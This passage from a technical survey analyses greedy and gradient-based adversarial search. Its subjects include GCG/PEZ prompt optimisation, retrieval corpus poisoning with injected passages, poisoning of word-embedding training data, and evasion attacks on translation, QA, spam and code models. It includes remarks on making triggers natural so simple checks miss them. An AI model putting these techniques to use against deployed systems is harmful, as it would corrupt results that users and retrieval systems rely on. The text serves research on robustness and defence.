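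*GBDA* gives every position a probability distribution over the vocabulary, adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected score, and then takes the most likely token at each position. Because it treats the positions as independent, these tokens may score poorly in combination. In the city example, suppose GBDA stops with probabilities of 55% for "New" and 55% for "Angeles". The expected score is 3.7, but taking the most likely tokens gives "New Angeles", which scores 1. In Jones and colleagues' tests with senators' names, GBDA's success rate never exceeded 5%.

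An experimenter who can feed vectors directly into the model does not need to round them to tokens. Zhong and colleagues' OptiPrompt method feeds vectors in directly for fact retrieval. Using five free vectors, it reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's five tokens. Starting from the handwritten prompts raised OptiPrompt's accuracy to 48.6%.

Even without rounding, optimisation can make a prompt worse. On the two relations that link countries and capitals, the handwritten prompts scored 68.0%. OptiPrompt started from those prompts and ended at 59.6%. It was minimising the loss on its training examples, so the score probably fell because those examples differ from the test facts.

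Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, compared PEZ and GCG at recovering the prompt behind a generated image. They scored prompts with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. They also tested a random search that worked like GCG but drew its tokens without the gradient. Each method ran for 3,000 steps.

GCG and random search found prompts close to their best within about 25 steps and then hardly improved. Both tested 512 candidates per step, and GCG had no clear advantage over random search in recovering the original prompt or producing similar images. PEZ improved more slowly per step, but its final prompts were closer to the originals and produced more similar images.

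PEZ also used far less computation than GCG. Each PEZ step takes one forward and one backward pass, or about as much computation as three queries, so its full run was equivalent to about 9,000 queries. GCG had used 12,800 queries after 25 steps and needed 1.5 million for its full run. With equal computation, PEZ would clearly do better on this task. But Zou and colleagues found that GCG was effective in attacks on language models and PEZ was not. Williams and colleagues don't know why the ranking reverses. A result for one model and score is therefore a poor guide to which optimiser will work best on another.

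### When the score is only a substitute for the behaviour

Feature activation is an unusual target because the search can measure it directly. When the goal is a property of generated text, measuring it would often require generating a full reply for every candidate prompt. Most searches instead maximise the probability of a fixed output, which takes one forward pass per candidate.

Raising the probability of a target output does not always make the model more likely to produce it, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose a two-token target has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another token has a probability of 0.5 in the second position. The target's total probability is 0.36, but the model picks the other token. A three-token target with a probability of 0.6 at every step has a lower total, 0.216, yet the model produces it. Jones and colleagues point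 out that the model is certain to produce the target once its total probability reaches 0.5, because every token must then have a probability of at least 0.5.

For long replies, a search may score only the first few tokens and rely on the model to continue in the same way. Carlini and colleagues found that this usually works, but in a few cases the reply began with the target text and then retracted it. Checking the full reply after the search would catch these cases.

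A learned score can also mislead the search. When Jones and colleagues used a neural classifier to judge the model's output, ARCA found texts that were wrongly classified as showing the behaviour they wanted. They replaced the classifier with a simpler score that adds up a separate value for each token. The simpler score has fewer errors for the search to exploit, but it ignores how words combine.

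Williams and colleagues found the same problem with CLIP. All the search methods reached higher CLIP scores than the prompts that had produced the images. An ordinary image captioner, which did no searching, had lower CLIP scores than the search methods, but its captions were closer to the original prompts, with an average similarity of 0.397 compared with 0.346 for PEZ. Beyond some point, raising the CLIP score no longer brought the search closer to the original prompt.

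One common remedy is to reward natural wording. This can also make triggers harder to detect, since *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can catch the ungrammatical triggers of earlier work. In the image experiments, AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time, recovered the original prompts much better when its score included a language model's probability for the text. Cardoso and colleagues found no such benefit for GCG. Stronger penalties for unnatural text lowered the activations, and the penalty they tested with raters did not make the prompts noticeably easier to interpret. The results probably differ because the searches had different goals. People wrote the original image prompts, so natural wording brings the search closer to them, whereas a feature may respond most strongly to text that nobody would write.

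## Greedy attacks on translation, retrieval, training data and other discrete inputs

Greedy search needs only a score, a list of permitted changes and a limit on how many to make, so researchers have also used it on models that translate, answer questions or rank search results, and on inputs such as medical records.

### Translation and question answering

Tan and colleagues tested Morpheus on models that output text rather than a label. Morpheus can replace a word only with another form of the same word that has the same part of speech. For question answering, the search raises the model's loss. For translation, it lowers BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference. Attacking a translation model therefore requires the translated text and a reference, but not the model's probabilities.

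The table compares Morpheus with randomly inflecting every eligible word. F1, also out of 100, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model and measure | Original text | Random forms | Morpheus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer-big, English to French (BLEU) | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| ConvS2S, English to French (BLEU) | 40.8 | 27.7 | 17.3 |
| SpanBERT, answerable questions (F1) | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
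| BERT, answerable questions (F1) | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |

Tan and colleagues report a 56% drop for Transformer-big, but the drop calculated from their scores is 52%. Choosing forms at random causes 56% of the damage that Morpheus does to each of the two translation models, but only 19% and 30% for the question-answering models, so the search contributes much more there.

Part of the fall in BLEU may come from correct translations. If the attack changes "children" to "child", a correct French translation should change too, and it then matches the reference less well. Other translations are clearly wrong. When the attack changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox" to "Foxes" in a sentence about an air strike, Transformer-big produced a sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy.

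The choice of score also affects what the search can find. Tan and colleagues warn against using F1 to guide it, because F1 stays at its maximum for most candidates and then drops suddenly. If it takes three edits to change the answer, every possible first edit gets the same F1 score, so the search can't rank them. The loss can reveal a drop in the model's confidence before its answer changes.

The BERT and SpanBERT models in the table were trained on a dataset that includes unanswerable questions. The score of a BERT model trained only on answerable questions fell much less, from 93.1 to 82.8. Tan and colleagues think that models that can decline to answer tend to do so when the grammar is unusual.

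They then trained SpanBERT further on randomly inflected texts, using each form as often as it appeared in successful attacks. A new Morpheus attack lowered the retrained model's F1 to 82.8, compared with 69.5 for the original model under attack. Retraining lowered F1 on unaltered questions by less than two points. This training needs no search on the training texts. However, the frequencies came from attacks on the evaluation data, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new data.

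### One passage for many queries

A dense retriever returns the passages whose embeddings have the largest inner product with the query's. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) add a few artificial passages to a collection and try to get them into the top 20 results for queries the attacker has never seen. The search maximizes a passage's average inner product with a set of training queries. It starts from a real passage, can put any token in any of 50 positions, and uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist replacements.

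A passage can have a high average inner product with the queries and still not rank high for any of them. Suppose half the queries have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and a passage needs an inner product of 0.8 to reach the top 20. If passage embeddings have length 1, the passage with the best average is at about (0.71, 0.71). Its inner product with every query is about 0.71, so it never reaches the top 20. With two passages, one for each group, every query would have one of them in its top 20.

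Zhong and colleagues therefore divide the training queries into clusters and write one passage for each. The number of queries reached by at least one passage has diminishing returns, because a new passage adds only the queries that earlier ones miss. An attacker could also add passages one at a time, aiming each at the queries not yet reached. If each search found the passage that reaches the most remaining queries, this would reach at least 63% as many training queries as the best set of the same number of passages.

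Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table shows the share of test queries with an artificial passage in the top 20 results, on a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Each cell gives the original result, then the reproduced one.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
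| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |

A difference in the model or the settings seems more likely to explain the 0.5% for Contriever-ms than the misprint that Li and colleagues suspect, because the original results for 10 and 50 passages are also much lower than the reproduced ones.

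Contriever is so vulnerable partly because an inner product grows with the length of the embedding. In the example above, a passage with an embedding of length 1.2 would have an inner product of 0.85 with both groups and reach the top 20 for every query. In a related experiment on a collection of arguments, Li and colleagues found that the embeddings of artificial passages for Contriever averaged 8.51 in length, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. For Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65.

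They also cut the time needed to write a passage from four hours to 15 minutes, mainly by replacing the queries in each batch with their average embedding. This replacement is exact when the score is an inner product, though they present it as an approximation. The average of the inner products equals the inner product with the average, so the gradients are equal too. Any difference in success between the two programs must therefore come from something else in the code or from chance. With one passage against Contriever-ms, the faster program's success rate had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points over five random starts, so a single run is weak evidence.

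The passages work on new topics but rarely on new models. Fifty passages optimized for Contriever on general-knowledge questions reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions about finance. Zhong and colleagues also tested passages on retrievers they weren't optimized for, and the success rate was below 0.5% for closely related models and zero for others. Li and colleagues also found that most success rates on other models were zero.

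The search failed completely against BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The optimised passages repeated a single token, such as "what". Common question words probably raise a passage's average score over many queries, but not enough to outrank a passage that contains a query's rarer words.

### Adding text to training data

An attacker can also change the text a model learns from. *Humpty Dumpty* describes an attack on word embeddings, which programs compute from how often words occur near each other in a large collection of text. The attacker adds short word sequences to the collection so that a chosen word is close to another in the trained embeddings.

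Retraining the embeddings to test each possible addition would take far too long, so the search uses a formula that predicts the similarity of two words from their co-occurrence counts. In each round, it increases the count that gives the largest gain per unit of added text. A separate program then turns the final counts into word sequences.

The experiment used GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia and 100 random pairs of words. The attack added at most 1,250 sequences per pair and moved the first word's median rank among the second word's neighbours from 192,073 to 2. In 72 pairs, the first word was then in the top ten. The formula was therefore accurate enough to guide the search, although the search never measured the true score.

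*Humpty Dumpty* also proves that greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value of the formula. The proof assumes that the value is never negative, never falls when a count rises, and is submodular, which provides the diminishing returns that the 63% bound needs. It also assumes that every step has the same size, 0.2, and uses the same amount of text. The limit on added text then becomes a limit on the number of steps, which the bound requires.

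When changes use different amounts of the limit, choosing the change with the most gain per unit used has no such guarantee. Suppose the limit is 100, one change gains 2 and uses 1 unit, and another gains 100 and uses all 100. Greedy search takes the first change because it gains more per unit, then has too little left for the second, and ends with 2% of the best gain. This matters little when every step uses a tiny share of the limit, as it does here.

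Submodularity is the more doubtful assumption. The formula includes terms of the form max(ln(count) − b, 0), which are zero until the count passes a threshold. Suppose b = 1 and the count starts at 1. The first eight steps of 0.2 gain nothing and the ninth gains 0.03, so returns increase instead of diminishing. A search limited to steps of 0.2 would not start, because the first step gains nothing. The actual program also allows steps of up to 6. One step of 6 gains 0.95 and a second gains 0.62, so returns diminish with larger steps, but the theorem does not cover this version of the search.

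*Humpty Dumpty* supports the assumption by tracking changes that had a positive gain at one step of the search. Nearly all of them had an equal or smaller gain at the next step. But this excludes changes whose gain rose from zero, which is how the threshold breaks submodularity.

Allowing the attacker to delete text as well as add it made almost no difference. The paper describes a slight advantage from deletions, but its printed results for three word pairs show one tie and two slightly lower values with deletions allowed. If the printed results are right, this is another case where greedy search did worse with more options.

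### Spam filters and other categorical data

Early work on spam filters involved simpler models and put more emphasis on how much each change burdens the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) studied a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a weight for each word in an email. The spammer's task is to find the least burdensome set of changes that gets a message through.

If all changes have the same cost, making those with the largest gains first is optimal. If costs differ, greedy search can end up with a higher total cost than necessary. Suppose a message needs a gain of 10. Change A gains 9 at a cost of 3, and change B gains 10 at a cost of 4. Greedy search makes change A first because it gains more per unit of cost. It then has to add B to reach 10, for a total cost of 7, although B alone would have been enough at a cost of 4. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this by using dynamic programming,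 which builds the lowest-cost solution from solutions to smaller problems.

Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who learns only whether each message gets through. For linear filters with yes-or-no features, where every change counts equally, their method starts from a message that the filter accepts and makes it more like the spam. It undoes any change to the spam that isn't needed to get past the filter, and replaces two changes with one wherever the message would still get through. When neither move works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If it had more, some change in the smallest possible set would lower the spam score at least as much as two that the search had kept, so the search could have replaced those two with it.

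*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) attacks neural networks that classify Yelp reviews, sequences of 20 security logs, records of 5,000 yes-or-no behaviour signatures of Windows programs, and patients' diagnosis codes. The score is the classifier's confidence in a wrong label minus its original confidence in the correct one.

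Their method, FEAT, treats the choice of feature as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses the gradient to shortlist features, then picks the one with the highest total of average past reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. After ten rounds, a feature tried five times with a steady reward of 0.6 gets a bonus of ln(10)/5 ≈ 0.46, for a total of 1.06. A feature tried once with a reward of 0.4 gets a bonus of 2.30, for a total of 2.70, so FEAT tries it next.

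Bao and colleagues compare FEAT with two greedy methods. FSGS tests each new feature together with every subset of the earlier changes, so its queries roughly double with each round. OMPGS does the same for features that the gradient shortlists. The table gives success rates, with average queries in brackets:

| Data and limit on changes | FSGS | OMPGS | FEAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 6 | 97% (24,000) | 96% (7,000) | 97% (887) |
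| Security logs, 5 | 80% (37,000) | 77% (127) | 92% (111) |
| Program signatures, 14 | 88% (213,256) | 80% (27,758) | 91% (5,923) |
| Diagnosis codes, 6 | 84% (58,000) | 94% (35) | 94% (20) |

OMPGS is the fairer comparison for FEAT, because both use gradients. FEAT matches or beats OMPGS everywhere, and its lead on the security logs is 15 percentage points. Some FSGS attacks probably fail because of the limit of 1,000 seconds per input, since FSGS averaged 482 seconds on the diagnosis codes.

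The query counts for FSGS also overstate how many queries greedy search needs. On the program signatures, the average count for FSGS corresponds to between five and six rounds. Exact greedy search, which keeps its earlier changes fixed, would need only 25,000 to 30,000 queries for that many rounds.

Bao and colleagues prove a bound on FEAT's regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best single feature. This does not limit how far FEAT can fall short of the best attack, because an attacker needs a good combination of features and changing the same one again may add nothing. The bound also assumes that each feature's rewards stay stable, but they can shift as other features change. FEAT regularly restarts the bandit search to reduce this problem.

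FEAT uses no domain knowledge, so it does not check that an altered record makes sense. For example, a changed set of signatures may not correspond to any working program.

### Choosing where and what to change in a program

An attack on source code must not change what the program does. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, rename variables, parameters and fields, or insert print statements with arbitrary text. The victim model summarises code, and the score is its loss on the correct summary.

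The attacker may change at most k sites. Renaming a variable changes every occurrence but counts as one site. An earlier attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) picked sites at random and optimised only the new names. Srikant and colleagues optimise both the sites and the names, and report about 1.5 times the earlier attack's success rate, so the choice of sites matters a lot.

Their method uses gradient steps instead of greedy search. It gives each site and each possible token a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights and then samples a program from them. Adjusting both sets of weights together can lead to a poor local optimum. Suppose changing a site raises the score by 1 with a good token and lowers it by 1 with a bad one. If z is the site's weight and u is the good token's, the expected gain is z(2u − 1). When u starts at 0.2, the gradient pushes z towards 0. Once z reaches 0,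 u has no effect on the score and the search stops, even though setting both weights to 1 would raise the score by 1.

Srikant and colleagues found that alternating between sites and tokens worked better, although it took about twice as much computation per round. In this example, alternating helps only if the search adjusts the token first. Exact greedy search would find the gain in its first round because it tests every token at every site, but with 20 sites and 10,000 tokens, that round would take 200,000 queries.

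### Additive effects, joint changes and unequal costs

Comparing the usual Morpheus search with the version that chooses each word's form separately gives a rough measure of how much interactions between the choices matter in two of these settings. Separate choices lowered Transformer-big's BLEU to 20.9, almost as far as the usual search did. Even if the printed percentage for the usual search is right and its printed score is wrong, separate choices produced 92% of the drop that the usual search did. For SpanBERT on answerable questions, they produced only 74%.

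The effects on translation therefore seem close to additive, perhaps because an error in one part of a sentence often leaves the rest of the translation intact. Greedy search suits such tasks, as it suited the linear bot detector, where hill climbing nearly always found the same minimum as A*. There is more reason to retest words after each change in question answering.

When changes have to be made together, the result of a greedy search depends on what counts as one change. Renaming a single occurrence of a variable would usually break a program, so a search that had to keep the program working could not rename the variable one occurrence at a time. Treating all the occurrences as one site solves this. Word substitutions are harder to group because nobody can list all the useful combinations in advance. For these, Liu and colleagues found that a search able to undo and exchange changes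 always did at least slightly better than greedy search.

Greedy search can fail when changes have different costs, even if their effects are additive. When the total cost is limited, the attacker can run greedy search by gain per unit of cost, then compare the result with the best single change that fits the limit. Keeping the better of the two guarantees at least half of the best possible gain when effects are additive. This is because the greedy changes, up to and including the first one that doesn't fit, gain at least as much in total as the best permitted set, so either that last change or the ones before it must provide at least half.
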